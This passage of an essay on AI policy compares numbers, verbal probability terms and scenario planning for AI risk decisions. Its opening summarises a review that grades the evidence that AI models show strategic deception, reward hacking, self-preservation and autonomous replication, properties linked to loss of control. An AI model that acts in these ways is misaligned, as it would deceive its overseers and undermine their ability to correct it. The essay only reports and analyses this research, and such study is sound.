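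Each property then gets a label based on its studies. It is "highly plausible" if at least one study reaches that level and none provides weak or stronger evidence in the opposite direction. It gets a weak label if the best evidence is weak and mostly points in one direction. It is speculative if the evidence is split about equally or every study is speculative.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible: strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training signal), agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because its two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible, but this becomes "highly implausible" under conservative scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under generous scoring.

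Uuk and colleagues conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They state that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability. A danger can be likely but hard to study, and researchers can't responsibly let a model try to escape onto the open internet. The studies also stop at models released by mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones.

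The verdict of "weakly plausible" is a little odd, though, because situational awareness has a worse label. Uuk and colleagues say that the threat models treat the eight properties as necessary contributors, and if situational awareness is necessary, loss of control can't be more probable than situational awareness. They avoid the contradiction by not combining the labels, so the verdict only summarises the evidence on the separate properties. That is reasonable when nobody knows how the properties interact, but a regulator shouldn't read the verdict as a conclusion about the whole chain of events that would lead to loss of control.

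### Planning under deep uncertainty

Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on a model or on probabilities for its inputs. Planners test a proposed policy against many futures (often thousands, if they have a computer model) and identify the conditions under which it fails. They then change the policy and test it again, looking for one that does acceptably across a wide range of futures.

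In the constructed table, licensing the leading developers fails whenever capability is diffused, whatever happens to governance. The government therefore learns that it should keep track of how many developers can build frontier models. If c is the chance that capability stays concentrated, licensing has a higher expected score than screening and cyber defences when:

9c + 1(1 − c) > 5c + 6(1 − c), so c > 5/9, or about 56%

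Officials who put c at 70% and 95% can agree on licensing without settling their disagreement. If their estimates are on opposite sides of 56%, they may prefer screening because it is acceptable either way. But if c is really 80%, screening has an expected score of only 5.2, compared with 7.4 for licensing.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply these ideas to AI emergencies. They argue that governments usually "predict, then act", ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for the worst. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was central to COVID-19. Ranking a pandemic first was correct, so this example supports testing plans against variations more than it supports giving up on probabilities.

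Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of AI threat, including loss of control and AI-assisted biological attacks. For each, they defined three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario. They applied several decision rules to the ratings, such as counting only actions that help without backfiring, rather than adding the ratings up.

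Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start on both without agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counts only decisive actions, which mobilising institutions met in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. These results are only a demonstration, because the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

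Mengesha and colleagues say they give the scenarios no weights. But ranking an action by the share of scenarios in which it helps gives each scenario the same weight, so the choice of scenarios partly takes the place of probabilities. They note that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, were about terrorism. A measure that helps only against terrorism could score up to 80% on that list, even if floods and storms were far more common.

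### What scenario sets leave out

Taylor's cone shows how a set of scenarios can miss an important future. In one of his 1988 scenarios the Soviet Union was a greater threat in 2020 than in 1990, and in another it was slightly less of a threat. "USSR becomes a democracy" was among the wild cards outside the cone. It was still a wild card in his October 1990 version, although the same paper mentioned the fall of the Berlin Wall and democratisation in the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

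Taylor's 1988 reply to this kind of objection was that a wild card can become plausible at any time, and that planners would then have to find a new baseline. He published a revised set of scenarios in 1993, and his *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* advises updating them at least every five years. Updating helps with the next plan, but it can't recover money already spent on the last one. Five years would also be far too long between updates for AI.

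Any two-by-two has gaps because it has only two axes. CFR's has no axis for the pace of progress, so a world where AI stalls and one where it improves explosively could both be Contested Hegemony. Each extra yes-or-no axis doubles the number of worlds, so there would soon be too many to discuss. Mengesha and colleagues' answer is to declare the axes in advance, so that critics can at least see what is missing. Another answer is to ask a wider range of people. Because experts can share the same blind spots, Kieslich and colleagues collected stories about generative AI and the news from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators.

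The other main criticism is that scenarios leave their likelihoods unstated, so readers supply their own. Detail can make a vivid story seem likely, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Scenario planners reply that a story stands for a family of similar futures and doesn't have to come true exactly. This is fair, but even planners who disclaim forecasting tend to make claims about likelihood. Taylor wrote that the real future would "more than likely" fall somewhere among his scenarios. Climate researchers have long disputed whether to put probabilities on theirs.

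Sarma and colleagues, who favour planning without precise probabilities, recommend challenging scenarios, especially ones that nobody has prepared for, because tools built for hard cases often work in easier ones too. This argument is convincing for a crisis team or a secure line to Beijing, which cost little and help in many situations, but much less so for an expensive measure that helps in only one scenario. If a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $50 billion of damage in that scenario, it pays for itself only if the annual chance of such damage is above 2%.

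Ignoring likelihood would also give too much power to whoever writes the list of scenarios. If a government always chose the policy with the best worst case, one sufficiently frightening scenario could determine the decision. Excluding far-fetched scenarios is the obvious remedy, but it requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

There is little evidence on whether scenarios improve decisions. Taylor used the cone in a course for senior officers and admitted that none of the course's objectives offered an immediate way to measure its effectiveness. The participants chose the best essays by consensus. A stronger test would be to give scenarios to a randomly chosen half of an agency's planning teams, then put every team's plan through the same surprise crisis exercise.

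## Are numbers better than words and categories?

Many official assessments describe an event as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility" and leave readers to work out what that means. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately gave it about a 30% chance of success, but wrote only that it had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report expected readers to take this as "not too good". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, which failed within days.

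### How differently do people read the same word?

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent had run into this problem ten years earlier, when he and his colleagues called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" in an estimate. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that he had meant about 65%, while a State Department official had thought the phrase meant something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

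Kent proposed giving each term a fixed meaning, such as about 75% for "probable". US intelligence agencies now have a standard of this kind, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203):

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

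A scale like this only helps if readers use it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own list of defined terms, and David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood them. Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

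Writers don't always use the scale either. Friedman and colleagues point out that US agencies included one in their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, but in their key judgements the agencies wrote "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" instead of using any of its terms. Strictly, confidence describes how good the evidence is, so someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A writer who uses "high confidence" may mean "very likely", but readers can't be sure.

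### What does rounding cost?

The usual defence of words is that numbers convey more precision than analysts have. One scholar, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. If there is no real difference, rounding the numbers should do no harm.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people answered 380 questions on topics such as elections, economic growth and North Korean nuclear tests. The researchers rounded the forecasts into bins that match the categories in official language. Phrases such as "we judge" give two bins, because they only indicate that a claim is probably true. Low, moderate and high confidence give three, and a scale like ICD 203's gives seven.

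Rounding forecasts consistently made them less accurate, including when they were rounded to the seven-bin scales that analysts are supposed to use. The result held across question types, time horizons and scoring rules, and it didn't depend on extreme forecasts. Forecasters also didn't have to be unusually educated or good with numbers for their precision to be useful.

The loss depends heavily on the number of bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Rounding each one to the middle of a bin of width w raises her average Brier score by w²/12. That increase is 0.021 with two bins, 0.009 with three and 0.002 with seven. If her original score was 0.15, seven bins make it only about 1% worse, which a busy official could reasonably ignore.

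But coarse categories reduce accuracy more for some forecasters and events than the average suggests. In comments reported by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, said that the most accurate forecasters' beliefs were the ones being discarded. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precision improved accuracy especially on very rare events. Both claims make sense, because good forecasters have more information to lose, and a bin that covers only a few percentage points can still include probabilities that differ by a large ratio. An analyst limited to ICD 203's terms would probably write "almost no chance" for both of LEAP's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress), which would hide a twelvefold difference.

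Rounding can also improve a forecast. If an analyst gives events a 99% chance and they happen only 85% of the time, rounding her forecasts to 93% lowers her average Brier score by about 0.013. Friedman and colleagues' result therefore shows that tournament forecasters weren't overconfident enough for rounding to help them overall. That may not hold for every policy analyst, or for forecasts about 2100.

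Numbers might also affect how people behave. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. However, putting their own judgements into numbers made participants more overconfident, especially the less accurate ones. This is a reason to give forecasters training and feedback, but a weak reason to withhold numbers from people who use forecasts.

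### Why the same error can cost nothing or millions

Suppose a regulator calls any risk below 20% "unlikely", and a minister reads that as 10%. If one AI model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and another has an 18% chance, the minister's estimate is off by eight percentage points for both. Each error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.08², or 0.0064.

For each model, the minister can buy a $50 million precaution that would prevent the accident. It is worth buying if the chance of an accident is above 5%. She read "unlikely" as 10%, so she buys it both times. For the 18% model this is correct, since the precaution prevents $180 million of damage on average. For the 2% model it prevents only $20 million, so she wastes $30 million on average. The two errors were equal on the Brier score, but only the second changed her decision.

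If the precaution cost $150 million, she would buy neither, and the mistake would be leaving the 18% model unprotected.

ICD 203's terms would have distinguished the two models, because its scale has a boundary at 5%. A category is as useful as a number for a decision when its boundaries fall exactly where the decision changes. But different readers have different thresholds. A second minister, whose precaution costs 10% of the loss it would prevent, needs to distinguish a 6% risk from a 19% risk, and both are "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. A regulator who gives the number doesn't have to know each reader's threshold in advance.

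### Do scenarios help people judge likelihood?

A detailed scenario can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and the average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Their average answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave a reason why relations might break down, which made the breakdown easier to imagine.

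In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports a related problem. When he asked political experts to work through scenarios, they raised their probabilities for many different futures, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among the open-minded experts he called "foxes", who were usually the better forecasters. They seem to have been better at imagining how each scenario could happen, and so judged each one more likely.

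An organiser can make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by their sum. If a forecaster gives four futures 50%, 40%, 25% and 15%, the total is 130%, and the adjusted figures are about 38%, 31%, 19% and 12%. But this shrinks every number in the same proportion. If most of the excess came from one vividly described future, that future's probability will still be too high.

The case for scenarios is that people also neglect possibilities nobody has mentioned. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Those who saw a diagram with several major causes removed should have put about 47% there, but they put only 14%.

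A scenario that raises someone's estimate may introduce a bias or correct one. If the estimates for a list of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, some of them are too high, but they can add up to exactly 100% even when the list is missing an outcome. A scenario exercise about how customers could lose access to a model, for example, might well have alerted LEAP's question writers to the kind of order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

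A sensible safeguard is to have one group write the stories and extract the events in them, and another group, which hasn't read the stories, forecast each event from a one-sentence description.

### Should emissions scenarios have had probabilities?

Climate researchers have had the longest argument about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It described them as equally valid and gave them no probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was. He argued that if the experts wouldn't provide probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

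Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that future emissions depend on human choices and don't have probabilities in the way repeated physical measurements do. They thought researchers should study the full range of outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

Schneider was right about what readers would do. Many later studies treated the IPCC's highest-emissions pathway as "business as usual", and Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that people were presenting an increasingly implausible worst case as the expected outcome. Calling scenarios equally plausible doesn't stop readers from inferring how likely they are either. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn et al., 2019) quotes a manager at National Grid, the British energy network company, who declined to give its scenarios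 probabilities but called each one "equally plausible". The paper points out that this phrase itself suggests that no scenario is more likely than another.

A reader who turns "equally plausible" into equal probabilities will also get answers that depend on how the writers divided the future into scenarios. *Formalizing Scenario Analysis* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002) shows how to derive verbal labels from weighted scenarios. Its example is demand for satellite phones, as it might have looked in 1990. Demand is high in two scenarios, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and low in a third, with a weight of 0.7. High demand therefore has 1.0/1.7, or 59%, of the total weight, which counts as "probable" because it is at least half. If someone with no new evidence split the low-demand scenario into two versions and gave each a weight of 0.7, high demand's share would fall to 1.0/2.4, or 42%, and it would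 no longer be "probable".

Grübler and Nakicenovic were partly right, because some scenarios can't sensibly have probabilities. Wheatcroft and colleagues explain that a small set of exact price or emissions paths won't cover every possible future, and the chance that any of them comes true exactly is close to zero. To assign probabilities, scenario writers would have to use ranges, such as low, medium and high, and add a "something else" category. Wheatcroft and colleagues also suggest that the IPCC may have avoided probabilities because it is a body of national governments, whose behaviour could depend on what the scenarios showed.

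Both sides can be right because their arguments suit different decision-makers. A town planning a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, so it needs to know how likely each level of emissions is. Governments negotiating a climate agreement partly choose that level, so they mainly need to know how much warming each level would cause. In AI, Singapore has little influence over how many companies can build frontier models, so it needs to know how likely each number is. US officials who control chip exports can influence the number, so they need causal forecasts for each option.

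Some planners try to avoid the dispute with a rule called least worst regret. For each scenario, they calculate how far each option falls short of the best choice, which is its regret, then pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the minister's case, the regret would be $50 million if she bought the $50 million precaution and no accident was coming, and $950 million if she didn't buy it and an accident was coming. Under this rule, she would therefore buy it whether the risk is 18%, 2% or one in a billion. Wheatcroft and colleagues consider the evidence for the rule weak.

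### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

The best-known criticism of using numbers in AI policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, but argue that nobody has a good basis for these particular estimates. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss the older dispute over whether unique events can have probabilities, including the reply that every event is unique in some way.

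Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. She could extrapolate from past cases, but they think nothing in the past resembles losing control of superintelligent AI. She could deduce it from a reliable model, as astronomers partly do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such model of AI development exists. Or she could rely on judgement and point to her track record. They call such estimates guesses, and note that they vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

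They also say a track record can't expose someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These figures are much too high for a well-designed test, because they are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the difference in their Brier scores equals two standard errors after about 120,000 questions. If the organiser uses only events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,200 questions are enough. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 independent events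 and is right, about five should happen, and the chance that none do is less than 1%.

That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could detect such exaggeration, but it doesn't show that extinction forecasts are reliable. A forecaster could prove her skill on 1,200 rare events, such as bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and still have no idea how likely AI is to kill everyone. Their better argument is that skill may not carry over to such a different question.

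Their other main argument, about legitimacy, is that when a government restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification that doesn't rest on a controversial guess. They therefore want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

This last condition is too strict. It would rule out most insurance, including a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, since such precautions waste money if the danger is negligible. A reader of the essay similarly asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that the uncertainty applies equally to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

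A government also can't avoid judging the risk by ignoring the estimates. If it declines a precaution that would be worthwhile at a 1% risk, it is acting as though the risk were below 1%. It can use even very unreliable estimates by checking whether the disagreement between them affects its decision. The tournament's median extinction estimates were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Both medians support a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, and neither supports one that is worthwhile only above 10%. The choice of whom to believe matters when a measure's threshold falls between the two medians, as it could easily do for a costly restriction.

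A deeper problem, raised by another reader, is that policy needs an estimate of what an intervention would change, but for AI even the risk without intervention is hard to define, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A single probability of doom combines the danger of the technology with the effect of everything people will do about it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about headline numbers, but it is also a reason to ask forecasters better questions.

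Even a good number can mislead if the event is vague. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus forecast of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agree with the 96%, but only because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams, a measure they think means little for policy. People can also disagree about whether a given probability is large. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

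### RAND's advice

In 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND advised governments to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to structure scenarios rather than to optimise policy around one date. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

Their main reason is that the dates are fragile. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording the same concept can also move answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a weak signal, and give their highest rating to trends in computing power, levels of investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. An agency could therefore include an early-AGI scenario in its planning because forecasts have moved earlier, without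 deciding between 2031 and 2038.

They also recommend conditional questions. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether her decision would change that chance, so forecasters should say how the outlook differs under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. This is good advice if the questions are worded to get causal forecasts.

For some policies, Sarma and colleagues suggest relying on observations instead of forecast dates. Governments could base security measures on the capabilities AI systems have demonstrated, and help for workers on measured effects in the labour market. The researchers also want agencies to set explicit triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because AI has already passed several thresholds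 that once looked dramatic, and policy changed little.

A review is a reasonable response when nobody can foresee the context, but a government can easily keep a commitment to reconsider without taking any action. If a delay would be very harmful, the government would do better to decide at least the first step in advance, such as giving inspectors access to the system.

The advice is plausible, but RAND didn't test it. Language models wrote most of the report's text, and human researchers then checked and revised it, so its breadth shouldn't be taken as evidence that many experts independently agree.

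### Forecasts as signposts between scenarios

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a fuller combination in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners first write several scenarios for the distant future. They then identify nearer events that would suggest the world is heading towards one scenario rather than another, and ask forecasters for the probability of each event. The forecasts show which scenario is becoming more likely.

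Suppose planners think AI capability is equally likely to stay concentrated or to spread by 2035. As a signpost, they ask whether at least ten companies will have trained a frontier model by the end of 2028. They give this a 60% chance if capability is spreading and a 20% chance if it is staying concentrated, so their overall forecast is 40%. If the event happens, the probability of spread rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.4, or 75%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.4/0.6, or 33%.

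A live forecast can give an earlier signal, but it's harder to interpret. Suppose the crowd's forecast for the signpost rises from 40% to 55% during 2027. This might be because a tenth company has bought a lot of chips, which is news about the signpost and little else. The probability of spread is then 0.55 × 75% + 0.45 × 33%, or about 56%. But perhaps training has become much cheaper for everyone, which is news about the whole scenario. The planners then have to find the probability of spread, s, that would produce a 55% forecast:

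0.6s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.55, so s = 87.5%

The same rise in the crowd's forecast could therefore mean a small change or a very large one. Planners need the forecasters' reasons as well as their number.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tried a version of this in 2023. Before a two-day workshop, they wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how fast AI takes off and whether labs and countries cooperate. Experts then listed developments that would make each scenario more likely. The organisers matched about 20 of the most important ones to possible US policies or agreements between labs, and turned them into forecasting questions. Teams of AI specialists, policy specialists and professional forecasters answered them.

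In one forecast, the median probability that more than ten companies or governments would be at the frontier in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Officials need this sort of comparison, but only five or six people answered a typical question. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the median of six would have a standard error of about 10. The gap between the two medians could be more reliable than that if the same people gave both answers. Metaculus warned that the forecasts were not authoritative.

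A story from the workshop shows what signposts are for. In it, criminals use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the scandal leads to an international treaty that limits the training of large models. China, which still hasn't trained a model as good as GPT-4, complies because the treaty gives it access to computing power that it badly needs. In reality, Chinese companies passed GPT-4 well before 2026. Planners tracking a signpost question about Chinese models would have learned early that the treaty's main incentive was weaker than in the story. The idea that a scandal could lead to a treaty might still be worth keeping.

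The workshop is evidence that the method is practical, but not that it improves decisions. Nobody appears to have compared planners who used both scenarios and forecasts with planners who had only one or the other.

### Which form suits which decision?

The choice depends mainly on what the reader has to do next:

| Decision | Most useful form | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to pay for a precaution with a known cost | A number | The official can compare it with the break-even risk |
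| Which of several fixed responses to use | Categories with boundaries at the points where the response changes | Finer distinctions wouldn't alter the action |
| Which emergencies to rehearse | Scenarios | The aim is to find gaps in a plan, and a rehearsal is cheap |
| Which of two laws to pass | A causal forecast for each law | One overall probability doesn't show what either law would change |
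| Whether to restrict AI because of extinction risk | A range of estimates, with the break-even risk | A single figure would hide the disagreement |
| When to revise a long-term strategy | Scenarios with forecast signposts | The strategy can change before the distant outcome is known |

Words alone work best in conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker means. They also suit a writer who has only a rough idea, although "between 5% and 30%" is just as honest and harder to misread. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions, not replacing the descriptions with numbers. An analyst writing a warning could put "very unlikely (about 8%)" and then give the reasons. The Joint Chiefs could have added "about 30%" to their sentence about the Bay of Pigs without making it harder to read.
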